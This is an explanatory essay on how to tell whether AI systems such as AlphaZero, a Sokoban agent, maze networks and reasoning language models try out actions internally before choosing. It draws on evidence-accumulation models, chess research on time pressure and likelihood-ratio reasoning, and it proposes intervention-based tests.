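Psychologists have long used models of this kind to explain why people decide more accurately when they take longer. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces them to wartime statistical work by Alan Turing and Abraham Wald, who independently worked out how to sample evidence one item at a time and stop once it was strong enough. In 1960, Stone turned this into a model of human choice, in which a person adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes decisions slower and more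 accurate. The later diffusion model treats time as continuous. *Decomposing the effects of context valence and feedback information* describes the evidence as growing at an average rate v, with a random spread proportional to √dt over a short interval dt.

Heitz also cites the trade-off in bumblebees and house-hunting ants. *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* describes 32 rats that watched lights flash on their left and right, where each flash had a 75 per cent chance of being on the rewarded side. Most rats chose better when they waited longer. An observer who picked the side with more flashes would be right 75 per cent of the time after one flash, 84 per cent after three and 90 per cent after five. Such an observer gathers evidence about where the reward is, without imagining what would happen after going left or right.

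In the 1960s, Ollman proposed a rival explanation in psychology, that people mix instant guesses with slow, careful answers instead of gathering evidence gradually. Someone who takes longer on average is then more accurate only because they guess less often. The average gain fits both accounts, so researchers looked at finer details. According to Heitz, data from an easy colour task fitted the guessing model. In a harder task, Swensson set aside the likely guesses and found that accuracy still varied with response time, which guessing could not explain.

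Averaging explains some gains in AI systems, but not all. It works only if each sample has a partly new error. A tree search gets new errors because it evaluates different positions, so part of AlphaZero's gain may come from averaging, even though it also tries out moves. The Sokoban agent receives the same picture at every thinking step and processes it with the same weights, so it has no new noise to average out.

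A system that takes the most common of a language model's answers is also averaging, which makes the model's usual answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise. A vote over five independent attempts raises its accuracy to 68 per cent. If it is right only 40 per cent of the time, the vote lowers its accuracy to 32 per cent. A system that tested the answers reliably would gain in both cases.

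### Chess masters short of time

Psychologists who study chess masters disagree about a very similar inference. They want to know whether masters rely mainly on recognising patterns, which is fast, or on searching through possible moves, which is slow. If masters rely mainly on search, they should play much worse when they have little time.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that the grandmaster Garry Kasparov was only slightly weaker when he played about six strong opponents at once. They took this as support for the role of recognition. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied blitz tournaments, where players have less than 5 per cent of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ratings, though Burns also called search "undoubtedly important".

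Others think Kasparov's loss was large. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, cite a fall from 2,750 to 2,646 Elo, which would have dropped the world's best player to about 60th place. Whether 104 points is a lot depends on how much a player who relies on search would be expected to lose.

If six opponents left Kasparov a sixth of his usual time per move, he lost 2.6 doublings of thinking time (log₂ 6), and his performance fell by about 40 Elo per doubling. Chess programs that certainly search gain some 40 to 80 Elo per doubling once they already examine several hundred positions per move. Kasparov's loss is thus at the lower end of what a tree search would lose, so it is poor evidence against search. The comparison is crude, because people examine far fewer positions than programs do and playing six games at once is hard in other ways. With four more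 matches included, Kasparov's median performance was 2,682, which makes the loss smaller still.

That median comes from Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, a reply to a study by Chabris and Hearst. Their study compared grandmasters' slow games with games played at less than a sixth of the time per move. Blunders rose from 5.02 to 6.85 per 1,000 moves in the faster games, and Chabris and Hearst concluded that search matters more than earlier work had claimed. Gobet draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures, arguing that if search were the main factor, a sixfold cut in time should increase blunders by more than 36.5 per cent.

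This objection assumes that errors rise steeply as search shrinks, but the returns to search diminish, so a large cut can have a modest effect. A better argument, from Gobet, is that extra time also helps recognition. Players recognise patterns in the positions they imagine, and these patterns suggest further moves. A player with more time therefore searches more and recognises more, and the gain from extra time does not show how much each contributes.

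Vidulich and Tsang compared 20 grandmasters' play in normal games, where they averaged 3 minutes per move, and in blitz games, where they averaged 7.5 seconds. They used a chess program to measure how much worse each move was than the best one. The average loss was 0.20 pawns per move in normal games and 0.38 in blitz, and they see this as evidence that even elite players depend on deliberation. The result shows that slow processes of some kind matter, but it doesn't show that those processes consist of trying out moves.

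They also analysed world championship games, where players choose how long to think. Moves made in under a minute generally had a smaller average loss than slower ones, except just before a time limit. This is probably because players take longer over difficult positions, not because the extra thinking made their moves worse. Language models likewise write longer answers to difficult questions.

The evidence that masters try out moves comes from a study by Moxley and colleagues, described by Vidulich and Tsang, in which players thought aloud about a position for five minutes. The stronger players chose the first move they had mentioned 73 per cent of the time in easy positions, but only 22 per cent of the time in difficult ones. Their final choices were also better than their first suggestions. This shows that players considered and replaced candidate moves, which a drop in blitz results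 cannot show. However, *Intuition in chess* notes that players typically spend a couple of minutes getting their bearings before they propose a move, so even the first suggestion may not be an instant impression.

People also replace deliberation with training. Gobet recalls that the psychologist Adriaan de Groot judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, or 180 times as long.

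### How much a gain should count

A gain can be evidence of inner trial without proving it. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often one would see a gain in systems that try things out than in systems that don't:

likelihood ratio = P(gain given trial) / P(gain given no trial)

Multiplying the odds of inner trial before the observation by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

In an invented example, 95 per cent of systems with inner trial gain from extra time, and so do 60 per cent of systems without it. A gain is therefore about 1.6 times as likely in a system with inner trial (0.95/0.60). Observing a gain should raise a 50 per cent probability of inner trial to 61 per cent, and a 20 per cent probability to 28 per cent.

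The result depends far more on the 60 per cent, the assumed share of systems without inner trial that gain from time, than on the 95 per cent. If that share were only 5 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be 19, and a 50 per cent probability of inner trial would rise to 95 per cent. Nobody knows the true share. Dead-end filling, evidence accumulation and the square-root method all gain from time without inner trial, so it is not close to zero. But these procedures all suit their tasks, and a plain recurrent network gained nothing from waiting in Sokoban.

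Gains on many benchmarks do not add up to strong evidence either, because they are not independent. Ten observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, would give odds of about 100 to 1 if they were independent given the true state. *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) describes how a decision-maker can combine samples by adding the logarithms of their likelihood ratios, which requires the same independence. A network that improves on one set of mazes because information needs time to spread will improve on the next nine sets for the same reason, so the later gains add almost nothing.

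### When a system gains nothing

With the invented figures, finding no gain looks much more informative than finding one. It would happen in 5 per cent of systems with inner trial and 40 per cent of those without, so it would be evidence against inner trial by a ratio of eight to one. This ratio depends entirely on the assumption that systems with inner trial almost always benefit from more time, and that assumption fails in several cases.

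More search may not help a program that has already searched enough, like MuZero in Atari games, or one that has nothing left to gain, like a Connect Four program near perfect play. It also helps little when the program's predictions are wrong, as when KataGo faces an opponent trained to exploit its blind spot.

Some systems do a fixed amount of computing, so researchers cannot give them more time. One example is the chess network Leela, which looks ahead within a single pass. Guez and colleagues note that a deep network without memory could in principle repeat a procedure within one step, using one layer for each repetition. In an appendix, Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a deep, memoryless network they trained on Sokoban.

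Training can also teach a system to deliberate in fewer passes, so that extra time no longer helps even though the process behind the earlier gain remains. The lack of a gain is therefore good evidence against inner trial only if the system could have used the extra time, had room to improve, and made predictions accurate enough to help.

### The cases compared

The last three columns of the table each cover one condition for inner trial. The remaining condition, that any trial happens before the system acts, holds in every row because the computing comes before the move or answer.

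| Case | What researchers extended | Gain | What is known about the inside | Candidate | Predicted outcome | Choice depends on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-type programs | Positions searched | About 50–80 Elo per doubling in chess, 200 in Go | The search code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-pass chess network | Nothing | None possible | Later moves influence the first | Yes | In part | Not shown |
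| Sokoban agent | Steps before the first move | 4.7 points on medium levels | Routes grow, and blocked ones shrink | Yes | Only whether a route is open | Yes, for blocked routes |
| Maze networks | Passes through a loop | 97.3% of 59×59 mazes solved after training on 9×9 | Output nearly always matches dead-end filling | None found | None found | None found |
| Sudoku network (HRM) | Passes through a loop | Average error falls with each pass | It can settle on a wrong grid | A draft grid | No reliable check found | Not shown |
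| DeepSeek V3 with filler | Meaningless tokens | 31.1% to 61.0% on systems of equations | Intermediate values appear in the filler | None found | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion weights) | Reasoning tokens | 28.2% to 55.8% on AIME | The text, and little else | Often, in the text | Often, in the text | Not tested directly |
| Repeated sampling with a checker | Attempts | 15.9% to 56% of software faults repaired | An outside program selects | Yes | No, it runs the candidate | On test results |

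The size of the gain does not match what the right-hand columns show about inner trial. The maze networks improve greatly without any sign of inner trial, while the Sokoban agent improves by less than 5 percentage points and meets a narrow version of the definition. The units differ too much for an exact comparison, but a large gain is no better a sign of inner trial than a small one.

The failure to find inner trial also doesn't show that there is none. Researchers know the maze networks' method mainly from their outputs, and have searched the filler mostly for results they expected.

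### Defining planning by its effects

Guez and colleagues instead propose judging planning by behaviour. They look for an agent that copes with new situations, learns from little data, and makes good use of extra thinking time. They question why a definition of planning should require a particular mechanism, such as explicit look-ahead, rather than the foresight that mechanism produces, and whether it should exclude a network that has learned to copy a planner almost perfectly.

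Their Sokoban agent did well on all three. When they trained it on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training ones, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. After training on levels with four boxes, it lost only 3.5 per cent of its performance on levels with seven. Together with the thinking-time result, these findings are better evidence than any one of the three alone.

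This approach is useful because it lets researchers compare systems that work in completely different ways and doesn't assume that all planners resemble a tree search. Bush and colleagues, who do examine the agent's internals, also drop the requirement for an explicit model of the world. They require only that the agent predict the consequences of its plans by some method.

The philosopher Ned Block made the classic objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length and replies by looking up the next line. It would talk like an intelligent person, but all the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the entries. Similarly, a program could play Sokoban perfectly by looking up the best move for each position in a table, without considering anything.

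A defender of the behavioural definition can answer that nobody could build the table. Even on an open 8×8 grid, a player, four boxes and four targets can be placed on separate squares in about 17 trillion ways, and inner walls make this number many times larger. The agent that FAR.AI studied has 1.29 million weights, so if it can handle levels it has never seen, it cannot be relying on a complete table. A simple table would also fail the thinking-time test, because its entries do not improve while the machine waits. Block could add separate entries for each length of wait, but the table would then have to be even larger.

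One could also accept that the table plans, taking "planning" to mean only acting with foresight, however the system achieves it. That use of the word is consistent, but then planning is no longer evidence of inner trial, which is a claim about how the system arrives at its action.

Dead-end filling is a more troublesome example than the table because it is simple and real. It works on new mazes, needs no training data and gives better answers with more passes. It therefore has all three properties within its domain, yet it never considers a course of action. Guez and colleagues could reply that their tests are meant for harder tasks such as Sokoban, where a mistake can be irreversible. A simple shortcut is less likely in such tasks, but the tests themselves don't rule one out.

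The network that copies a planner is also a problem for their own list. If it chooses its move in a single pass, it may match the planner at the search length it learned from, but unlike the planner, it cannot use extra time. It would therefore fail the thinking-time test, although they introduced the network as a case that a definition of planning should perhaps include.

The choice of definition matters in practice when conditions change. When the Sokoban agent failed on large zig-zag levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found the cause and a partial remedy by examining its weights. The agent's behaviour had not revealed the cause.

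### Trial in text and in outside code

Whether a trial counts as inner depends on what we count as the system. AlphaZero's network does not try out moves in a single run, but the whole program does, because its search code calls the network on one imagined position after another. It would be odd to deny that AlphaZero tries moves internally just because programmers wrote the search code by hand.

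The same applies to a language model that writes out its reasoning. The text is outside any single run of the network, but it is part of the process that leads from the question to the answer. A person who works through chess variations on paper is also trying them out before making a move. A model that writes down a plan, predicts a problem and changes the plan meets the definition of inner trial if the written prediction actually affects what it does next. The text makes such a trial easier to find but does not prove that it took place, because models sometimes settle on an answer before they write the reasoning for it.

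In repeated sampling with a checker, the outside program, rather than the model, does the trying out. The combined system runs a repair in a safe copy and observes the result instead of predicting it. This is ordinary trial and error in a setting where errors do little harm, and it is more like testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel than imagining its flight.

The boundary between inner trial and action is harder to draw for an agent that can use tools. Running a program in an isolated copy of a project can still be an inner trial, because the agent can throw away a failure, but deleting a customer's file to see what happens is already an action. A trial is inner if the agent can still drop the candidate without consequences, regardless of whether the computing takes place in weights, text or another program.

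### Better tests

A gain concentrated on problems where first impressions mislead separates inner trial from its rivals better than an average gain does. A system that tries out moves should benefit most when an attractive move has a hidden flaw. The Sokoban agent fits this pattern, because in several of the levels it solved only after waiting, it pushed a box too early when it didn't wait. Moxley and colleagues' chess players also changed their minds more in difficult positions. But a system in which information spreads slowly would show the same pattern whenever the flaw lies far away on the board. Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by matching problems by distance and varying only whether the obvious first move is wrong.

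It is more informative if a system takes extra time unprompted and where it is useful, as the Sokoban agent does. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, looked for the same behaviour in more than 12 million online games. For each position, they used Stockfish to find the moves that looked best after a one-step search and after a 15-step search. They measured the benefit of computation as the difference between the two moves' chances of winning, as estimated by the deeper search.

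Players thought longer where this benefit was greater. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was 0. The relationship was somewhat stronger among better players. Players also took longer in positions where the deeper search confirmed the obvious move, if the evaluations were uncertain enough that it could have favored a different one. That makes sense, because they couldn't know the result before doing the calculation.

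Still, a system can take more time where it is needed without trying anything out. In the accumulation models, weak evidence takes longer to reach the threshold, so difficult decisions are automatically slower. People can also adjust the threshold. When Kira and colleagues cancelled some trials in which their four participants were slow to judge the direction of moving dots, the participants began to decide faster and less accurately. The task involved no sequence of actions to imagine. Good timing therefore shows that a system responds to difficulty or uncertainty. This response is useful for inner trial but can occur without it.

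Changing the rules is a harder test. Suppose that, just before a game, the rules of chess change so that stalemate counts as a win for the player who causes it. A tree search with the new rule in its code can immediately find moves that exploit it, even though its network was never trained on such a game. A system that relies on stored reactions will play as before. The change must affect what actions lead to, not just the layout of the board, because dead-end filling also responds immediately to a new wall.

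Success on this test is strong evidence that a system works out consequences afresh, at least if it has not practised similar rule changes. Failure is only weak evidence that it does not, because a system that tries things out with an outdated model looks much like one that does not try them out at all. MuZero, for example, searches with a model it learned under the old rules, so it would keep predicting the old results until it had trained again.

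The best test for inner trial is to change a candidate's predicted outcome and see whether the agent's choice changes accordingly. Bush and colleagues' interventions mostly changed the plan, so they do not show why the agent prefers one plan to another. Taufeeque and colleagues came closer to this test. They removed the signal that a route was blocked, and the agent kept the route.

Even this kind of intervention needs a control. If researchers raise a number inside a network and a move becomes more likely, the number may be a prediction of how the move turns out or a preference for the move. To tell these apart, they would have to change the outcome that the network represents, such as whether a piece is still on the board three moves later, without changing the candidate move. The assessment of the move should change, and the choice with it. They would then repeat the change while holding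 the assessment at its original value. If the choice no longer changes, the represented outcome was affecting it through the assessment, as inner trial requires. In a language model's written reasoning, researchers could replace "this loses the rook" with "this wins the rook" and generate many continuations. They would check whether the model now chooses the move more often and whether that depends on the assessment it writes afterwards.
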